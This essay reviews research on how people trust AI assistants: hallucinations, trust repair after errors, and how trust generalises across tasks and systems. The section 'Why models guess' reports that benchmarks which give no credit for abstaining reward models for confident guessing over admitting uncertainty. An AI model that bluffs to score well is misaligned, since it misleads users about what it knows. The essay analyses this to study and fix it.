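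Someone who sees an aid fail at an easy task reasonably infers that it will also fail at harder ones. That inference is usually right for a person or a simple detector, but it is less reliable for language models, which can fail at things a child can do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered two or three each time, when the correct answer is one. A user who sees this may stop trusting the model's answers about chemistry, which could be much better than its letter counting.

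The reverse error is probably more common. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the same model gave three different wrong dates. Few users would recognise any of them as wrong. Trust therefore probably depends too much on obvious errors and too little on hidden ones.

### Trust after an error, and repairing it

People who have knowingly encountered hallucinations often keep trusting assistants. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of those who used language models, 68% reported encountering a hallucination. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant one. Some of the significant decreases appear to have happened during the survey, when respondents who had not known that models hallucinate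 saw an example.

Unchanged trust can be reasonable if people expected mistakes, and 11% said they deliberately trusted the assistant less when the stakes were higher. But more than half of those who had encountered hallucinations recognised them by the poor quality of the content. They probably missed well-written errors, and so left them out when judging how often errors occur.

Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third answer. Participants' ratings of their trust in the model dropped at once and recovered slowly, more slowly than their ratings of each answer's reliability. Each participant also had confidence scores, an explanation of the system's capabilities, or a way to give feedback and exert some control. Trust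 recovered in the same pattern with all three. Some people said they still distrusted the model despite its later accuracy.

Careful reasoning would produce some of this slow recovery. For someone who starts out treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the best estimate of the model's accuracy after s correct answers out of n is (s + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 75% after two correct answers, 60% after the error, 80% after five more correct answers and only 91% after all 20. The estimate also rises quickly at first and then more slowly, much like the recovery in the experiment. A stronger sign of overreaction is that trust lagged behind people's own ratings of reliability.

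The experiment doesn't show that repair is useless. Everyone received one of the three strategies, so it couldn't compare repair with no repair, and groups of about 23 could reliably reveal only large differences (a d of about 0.8). *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. People built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant, and trusted it more when it openly admitted its mistakes than when it made no attempt at repair. Admitting them early tended to work better.

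Repair of this kind depends on someone detecting the error. An assistant cannot apologise for inventing a ruling if neither it nor the user has noticed. Asking again also tends not to expose errors. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 81 trivia questions that it still got wrong after the user had asked once more. Continuing to ask up to the fifth turn corrected two answers, and starting a new chat corrected none.

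In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people view 14 images with a classifier that wrongly flagged at most one of them as dangerous. Both the severity and the timing of that false alarm affected trust. The researchers warn that designers could exploit this by arranging for a session to end well, which would raise trust without making the system more accurate.

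### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to two stages of training. A model first learns from a large body of text, and some facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model will in theory give false answers to at least about a fifth of questions about birthdays. More generally, producing valid statements is harder than recognising them. Kalai and colleagues show that a model produces errors at least roughly twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is valid.

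Developers then adjust the model, and they could teach it to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for that answer, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average. In an invented example, two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one abstains and the other guesses, with a 20% chance of being right each time.

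| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, errors free | Score, errors cost 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious model | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Bold model | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the test's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

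for answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a target of 75% the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). The penalty works like the threshold of an alarm. Ordinary scoring sets it at zero, so that the model always answers, and a higher penalty makes it stay silent more often.

This account explains why developers have little incentive to train models to abstain, but it does not measure how much of the problem comes from scoring. Better scoring would help only to the extent that models can tell which of their answers are wrong. *Not One Belief* reports that Qwen2.5-7B, when given the option of abstaining, did so on 94% of the questions it persistently got wrong, but also on 62% of those it persistently got right. At those rates, if ten of 100 answers were wrong, the model would withhold about nine wrong answers and 56 right ones. Larger models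 may do much better, but the tradeoff is the same as with the pump, where a lower threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms.

### How often current models hallucinate

An assistant's hallucination rate depends on the questions, whether the model may abstain, and what counts as one error. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, a reply with 30 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one false claim. A developer could truthfully report either 1% or 26% as the hallucination rate.

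In the 2026 tests by Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash got eight or nine of 99 trivia questions wrong. With so few questions, the true rate for eight errors could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) tested ten small open models and reports an "FC rate", apparently short for false commitment, meaning that a model answered when it should have abstained. The rate ranged from 13% for a Qwen model to 43% for a Gemma one. Larger models did not always have lower rates, as the larger of two Ministral models had the higher one (38% against 25%). These small models are a poor guide to the rates of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

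Lower hallucination rates would not necessarily increase trust if developers achieved them through refusals. According to *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), earlier studies found that blunt refusals reduce users' satisfaction and lead some to abandon the conversation. An explanation may help. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people's trust in a robot fell after it broke that trust, then recovered by the end of the session to 7.89 among those given an explanation and 6.21 among the rest. However, the study used a robot rather than a chat assistant, and participants almost certainly noticed the breach of trust.

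Users see every refusal but don't notice most hallucinations. A user who checks one answer in five would notice about five of the bold model's 24 errors, but would see all 30 times the cautious model said it didn't know. If he counts both as failures, he will think the bold model is more reliable.

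## Trust across the many tasks of one assistant

Someone who catches an assistant inventing a court ruling may stop using it for law, stop using it altogether, or carry on as before. Trust generalisation is the effect that evidence about one task or system has on trust in another. It differs from dispositional trust, a person's general tendency to trust machines. Suppose two people who have never asked an assistant about tax both rate their trust in its tax advice at 5 out of 7. One gave the same rating before she had used the assistant at all, so her rating reflects her disposition. The other's rating rose from 3 to 5 after a month of cooking from its recipes, so he has generalised. A single survey can't distinguish the two, so researchers have to ask about an untried task before and after people see how the system does on another one.

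### One assistant, four accuracies

A smoke alarm does one job, so one pair of error rates describes it fairly well. Here is an invented assistant that does four.

| Task | Accuracy | Has the user seen it done? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting grammar | 98% | Yes |
| Summarising a news article | 92% | Yes |
| Explaining a tax rule | 75% | No |
| Finding a court ruling on a point of law | 55% | No |

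The assistant's average accuracy is 80%, which is 18 points too low for grammar and 25 points too high for court rulings. The average also depends on what people ask. If half of someone's requests concern grammar, 30% summaries, 15% tax and 5% court rulings, the assistant is right 91% of the time. If the shares are reversed, with 5% grammar, 15% summaries, 30% tax and half court rulings, it is right 69% of the time.

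The user in the table has checked many corrections and summaries and concludes that the assistant is right about 95% of the time. Her trust is well calibrated for those two tasks. If she applies the same figure to court rulings, she will expect five wrong answers in 100 and get 45, even though she has correctly judged every answer she has seen. In terms of the lens model, she is using the assistant's skill at correcting grammar as a cue to its legal accuracy. Performance on one task can therefore mislead people about another, much as a fluent style can.

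### Several devices on one panel

Human-factors researchers encountered a similar problem in cockpits, where an operator uses several automatic aids at once. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automatic systems.

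Keller and Rice tested the two strategies in 2010, in an experiment that Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) describe in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* People flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults, each with an aid that was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. An unreliable aid on one gauge lowered trust in the reliable aid on the other. The unreliable aid made up half of that system, but trust still fell across the panel in later experiments with four and then eight gauges, only one of which had an unreliable aid. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms damaged trust in the other aids more than misses did.

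Rice and colleagues then tested whether a description of a failure would be enough to reduce trust. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight, and some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people reported less trust in the masks and also in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat-back video. A second study, with 120 people and a hire car whose low-fuel light was faulty, found the same pattern for devices such as the antilock brakes. In both studies, trust fell by different amounts for different devices, so the loss was not purely system-wide. It may also have been partly reasonable for distrust to spread to other devices, because an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may neglect other equipment.

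The only personal characteristic that predicted the loss of trust in devices that had not failed was how negatively people felt when automated devices fail. It accounted for about a fifth of the variation in that loss. A person's disposition may therefore affect how far their trust generalises, but the researchers picked this predictor from 12 candidates, and each failure group had only about 50 to 60 people.

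Unlike a panel of gauges, an assistant uses the same model for every task. System-wide trust is a mistake when the aids are independent, but one model's abilities may well be correlated.

### Similar tasks and easier tasks

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied one machine doing several tasks, with 32 participants, mostly in their twenties. In the household half of the experiment, a real robot picked up objects or navigated a room. In the driving half, a simulated car parked or dealt with traffic. Each person sorted the tasks by type and difficulty, rated their trust in the machine for three of them, watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and then rated the three again.

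Trust changed more for tasks of the same type as those people had watched. Afterwards, their trust in a household task of the same type differed from their trust in the task they had watched by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type. Trust in tasks of the other type still changed somewhat, so their trust was neither fully component-specific nor fully system-wide.

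Difficulty also mattered. After people saw the car succeed at a driving task, their trust in it for an easier task differed from their trust for the task they had watched by an average of 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 for a harder task. Soh and colleagues report the same effect for household tasks, but appear to have printed the corresponding averages in the wrong order. After a failure, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, but the evidence for that was weaker. One participant reasoned that a robot that could not get around a stationary object would not manage to follow a moving one.

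They also built a mathematical model in which trust is a function of the task instead of a single number. In its Bayesian version, each task is a point in a space, and the similarity of two tasks depends on the distance d between them, roughly as

similarity = exp(−d²)

If the robot picks up a cup and trust in that task rises by one unit on the model's internal scale, trust rises by 0.78 units in a task at a distance of 0.5 and by 0.11 units in one at a distance of 1.5. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why trust gained from a success spreads more easily to easier tasks. To explain this, the model needs a separate estimate of how hard people think each task is. The model predicted people's trust in unfamiliar tasks better than existing models that treat trust as one number.

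General questionnaires on trust in machines reduce it to one number. In the same experiment, scores on one of them correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with people's trust in the machine on tasks of the same type and difficulty as those they had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in it on tasks of the other type. A survey that asks how much someone trusts ChatGPT may therefore mostly reflect how much they trust it on the tasks they already use it for.

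### From one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people generalising about language models. Each person estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

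For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They may have seen the subjects as separate, or their views of language models may have been too settled for one more answer to shift. To collect enough changes to study, the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would produce one. By the program's predictions, a wrong answer would change people's minds 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time. For example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would do little to raise confidence in the model's chemistry, but a wrong answer would probably lower it.

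This resembles the robot experiment. One possible explanation comes from a study whose abstract was posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). It found that people expect AI to do well and badly at the same tasks as humans, so they conclude too much when it fails at something people find easy or succeeds at something people find hard. Such inferences are less reliable for a language model than for a person. In examples from Vafa and colleagues, Llama-2, an open model from 2023, worked out an economic quantity but failed at arithmetic, and followed the players swapping positions in one football puzzle but not in an almost identical one. In a 2023 field experiment with knowledge workers, Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary of what AI can do the "jagged technological frontier".

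Uneven abilities can make a more capable model less useful. In an example by Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly judges that the first model is good only for arithmetic, so she gives it only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. After seeing the second model do well, she decides that it can handle all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it answers two thirds correctly.

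Whether she is worse off depends on how harmful a mistake is. Say a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and an unasked question earns nothing. For every arithmetic question she asks, the first model earns her 1 point and the second earns her 2 − c, which is less only if c is greater than 1. Jagged abilities therefore do the most harm where mistakes are serious.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this pattern in eight real models. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers, with wrong answers weighted more heavily for users who would want more certainty before relying on the model. A higher score is better.

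| Model | User wants to be 50% sure | User wants to be 99% sure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca 7B, a small model | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models for the relaxed user and the worst for the cautious one. The researchers conclude that large models can induce false confidence. But the evidence for a difference between models is weak. Their formula bases the cautious user's score almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that the model got wrong. That doubt averaged between 37% and 39% for both Alpaca and GPT-4, a gap of a point or two, estimated from 500 pairs of questions. The participants also had not rated these particular pairs, so the expectations came from the program that predicts people's beliefs.

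The more solid result is that people's expectations were too high for the wrong answers of all eight models, averaging a little over 60%. These models are now old, and people may have learned more about what assistants can do. Vafa and colleagues expect the way people generalise to change. Current models can still be hard to predict from one subject to another. For example, GPT-5's hedges corresponded to different probabilities on different kinds of question.

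### What right generalisation would look like

People generalise well if their expectations for a task they haven't tried match what the evidence they have implies about it. How much it implies depends on how closely performance on the two tasks goes together across assistants. If that relation is a straight line, the best guess is

expected accuracy on B = average on B + r × SD on B × z

where r is the correlation between accuracy on tasks A and B, SD is the standard deviation across assistants, and z is how many standard deviations above average this assistant is on A.

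The user in the invented example knows that her assistant gets 98% of grammar corrections right. Suppose assistants average 95% on grammar with a standard deviation of 2 points, so z is 1.5. Suppose also that they average 50% on court rulings with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the correlation between the two tasks is 0.2. She should then expect 50 + 0.2 × 15 × 1.5 = 54.5% on rulings, compared with 50% if the tasks were unrelated. Even if the correlation were perfect, she should expect only 72.5%, far below the 95% she assumed. Her main mistake was not knowing how hard court rulings are for assistants in general, which she could not have learned by checking grammar corrections.

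An assistant's performance on one task is evidence of how well it will do closely related tasks. Someone who has watched an assistant correct 200 emails well has good reason to trust it to correct a letter.

Users could get the missing averages from published tests broken down by task. Developers could also make a model's abilities easier to predict. Vafa and colleagues propose judging models by how reliably people can infer where they will succeed, and the best model by that standard may not be the one that answers the most questions correctly.

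### From one system to all of them

Trust in one system can also affect trust in another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered experiments on government decisions, with 3,724 participants. In a typical one, people read a news story in which either an algorithm or a person made a wrong decision on disability benefits in Arkansas. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely another algorithm or another person, depending on the story, was to make the same kind of mistake in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for algorithms and 4.84 for people (d = 0.36). The difference was almost the same for other benefit decisions in a nationally representative sample and in a group of technology workers.

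People saw algorithms as more alike than human officials, which appears to explain the result. In a later experiment, some participants read that the states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common. Their rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. Scores on a 16-question AI knowledge test made no detectable difference.

Every participant read about a failure, so it is unclear how much the story itself lowered expectations. Some participants may have expected more mistakes from algorithms to begin with. The effect of describing the algorithms as different is better evidence that people were generalising. None of the systems was a language model, and the second algorithm always did the same job as the first. If people generalise about assistants in the same way, a report that one chatbot had invented a court ruling would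 lower trust in its competitors' legal answers. That loss of trust would be partly reasonable, because developers train their models in similar ways.

### What people trust ChatGPT to do

In *Trust in AI Chatbots: The Perceived Expertise of ChatGPT in Subjective and Objective Tasks*, Ramrath, Scharmann and colleagues (2024) collected data from 602 German speakers and analysed 594 of them. Each person watched a video of ChatGPT doing one of four tasks. The researchers classed two tasks as objective (giving driving directions and explaining a biology term) and two as subjective (suggesting birthday presents and writing a poem).

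| Rating (1–5) | Objective task | Subjective task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived expertise | 3.66 | 3.34 |
| Trust | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Intention to use ChatGPT | 3.69 | 3.71 |

People thought ChatGPT more expert at the objective tasks (d of about 0.38). The difference in trust was much smaller (d of about 0.15). Ramrath and colleagues call it significant in their discussion, but a rough calculation from their averages puts it just short of significance. Intention to use ChatGPT was the same for both kinds of task. Since each person saw only one task, the experiment shows how opinions differ between tasks but does not show whether they spread from one to another. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have rated ChatGPT in general, although the instructions told them to think of the kind of task in the video. That would explain why perceived expertise varied with the task while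 intention to use did not.

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, 77 of them in computer science, and interviewed four. Overall trust in ChatGPT correlated at 0.55 with its perceived expertise. Its correlation with human-likeness was 0.14 and not significant. This agrees with other surveys in which perceived competence predicts trust well. The sample is too small to rule out a modest role for human-likeness, since the confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.31.

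The students also rated their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5 for each of 11 tasks. They trusted it most for summarising (3.05), explaining (3.02) and coding (3.01), and least for finding sources (2.19). A computer science student said he trusted it to debug code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". He can check the result at once, and a mistake leaves him no worse off.

Yet trust in finding sources had the strongest link to overall trust of any task (0.31). Bouyzourn and Birch interpret this as automation bias, in which people rely too much on output they cannot easily verify. That fits the ratings poorly, because most students gave ChatGPT little trust for finding sources. A simpler explanation is that only students who trust it in general are willing to trust it with references. Perceived expertise has a much higher correlation, although the paper's summary describes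 0.31 as the highest in the survey. The correlations for problem-solving (0.24) and gathering information (0.23) are also too close to 0.31 to rank the tasks reliably.

The low correlations are more informative about generalisation. Overall trust had almost no relation to trust in ChatGPT for summarising (−0.04) or coding (0.09), the two things students used it for most. They seem to have judged these familiar tasks separately. One interviewed student did generalise, though. After looking up references that turned out not to exist, he decided he couldn't trust ChatGPT "for more complex situations". Like the participants in the robot experiment, he extended his distrust after a failure to tasks he thought were harder.

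### Do people judge the brand, or AI as a whole?

One argument that the older findings transfer is that differences between tasks matter little. A user sees the same name and text box whatever she asks, so she may form a single opinion of ChatGPT, or of AI, and act on it. Trust would then be a single quantity, as older questionnaires assumed, and perceived competence could predict it as well as before.

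Several results support the idea that trust in one task or system carries over to others. Trust spread across unrelated gauges and aircraft systems, and from one state's algorithm to another's. Among the Edinburgh students, trust in ChatGPT correlated at 0.59 with trust in language models generally. In the German experiment, people were as willing to use ChatGPT after watching it write a poem as after watching it give directions.

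But a correlation of 0.59 means the two opinions share only about a third of their variation. The students also rated some tasks almost a full point above others on a five-point scale, which they would have no reason to do if they had only one opinion of ChatGPT. The studies are easiest to reconcile if people judge the tasks they know separately and rely on their general opinion for the rest. This is an inference from quite different kinds of research, and none of the studies followed people's trust as they used one assistant for several tasks over time.

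If it is right, the user's general opinion of the assistant matters most on tasks where she has no evidence, and that opinion rests on whatever she has been able to see. Suppose a developer improves the invented assistant's accuracy on court rulings from 55% to 85% and changes nothing else. A user who has only asked about grammar and news articles will trust it with rulings no more than before. If the update also introduced a few obvious spelling mistakes, she would probably trust it less.
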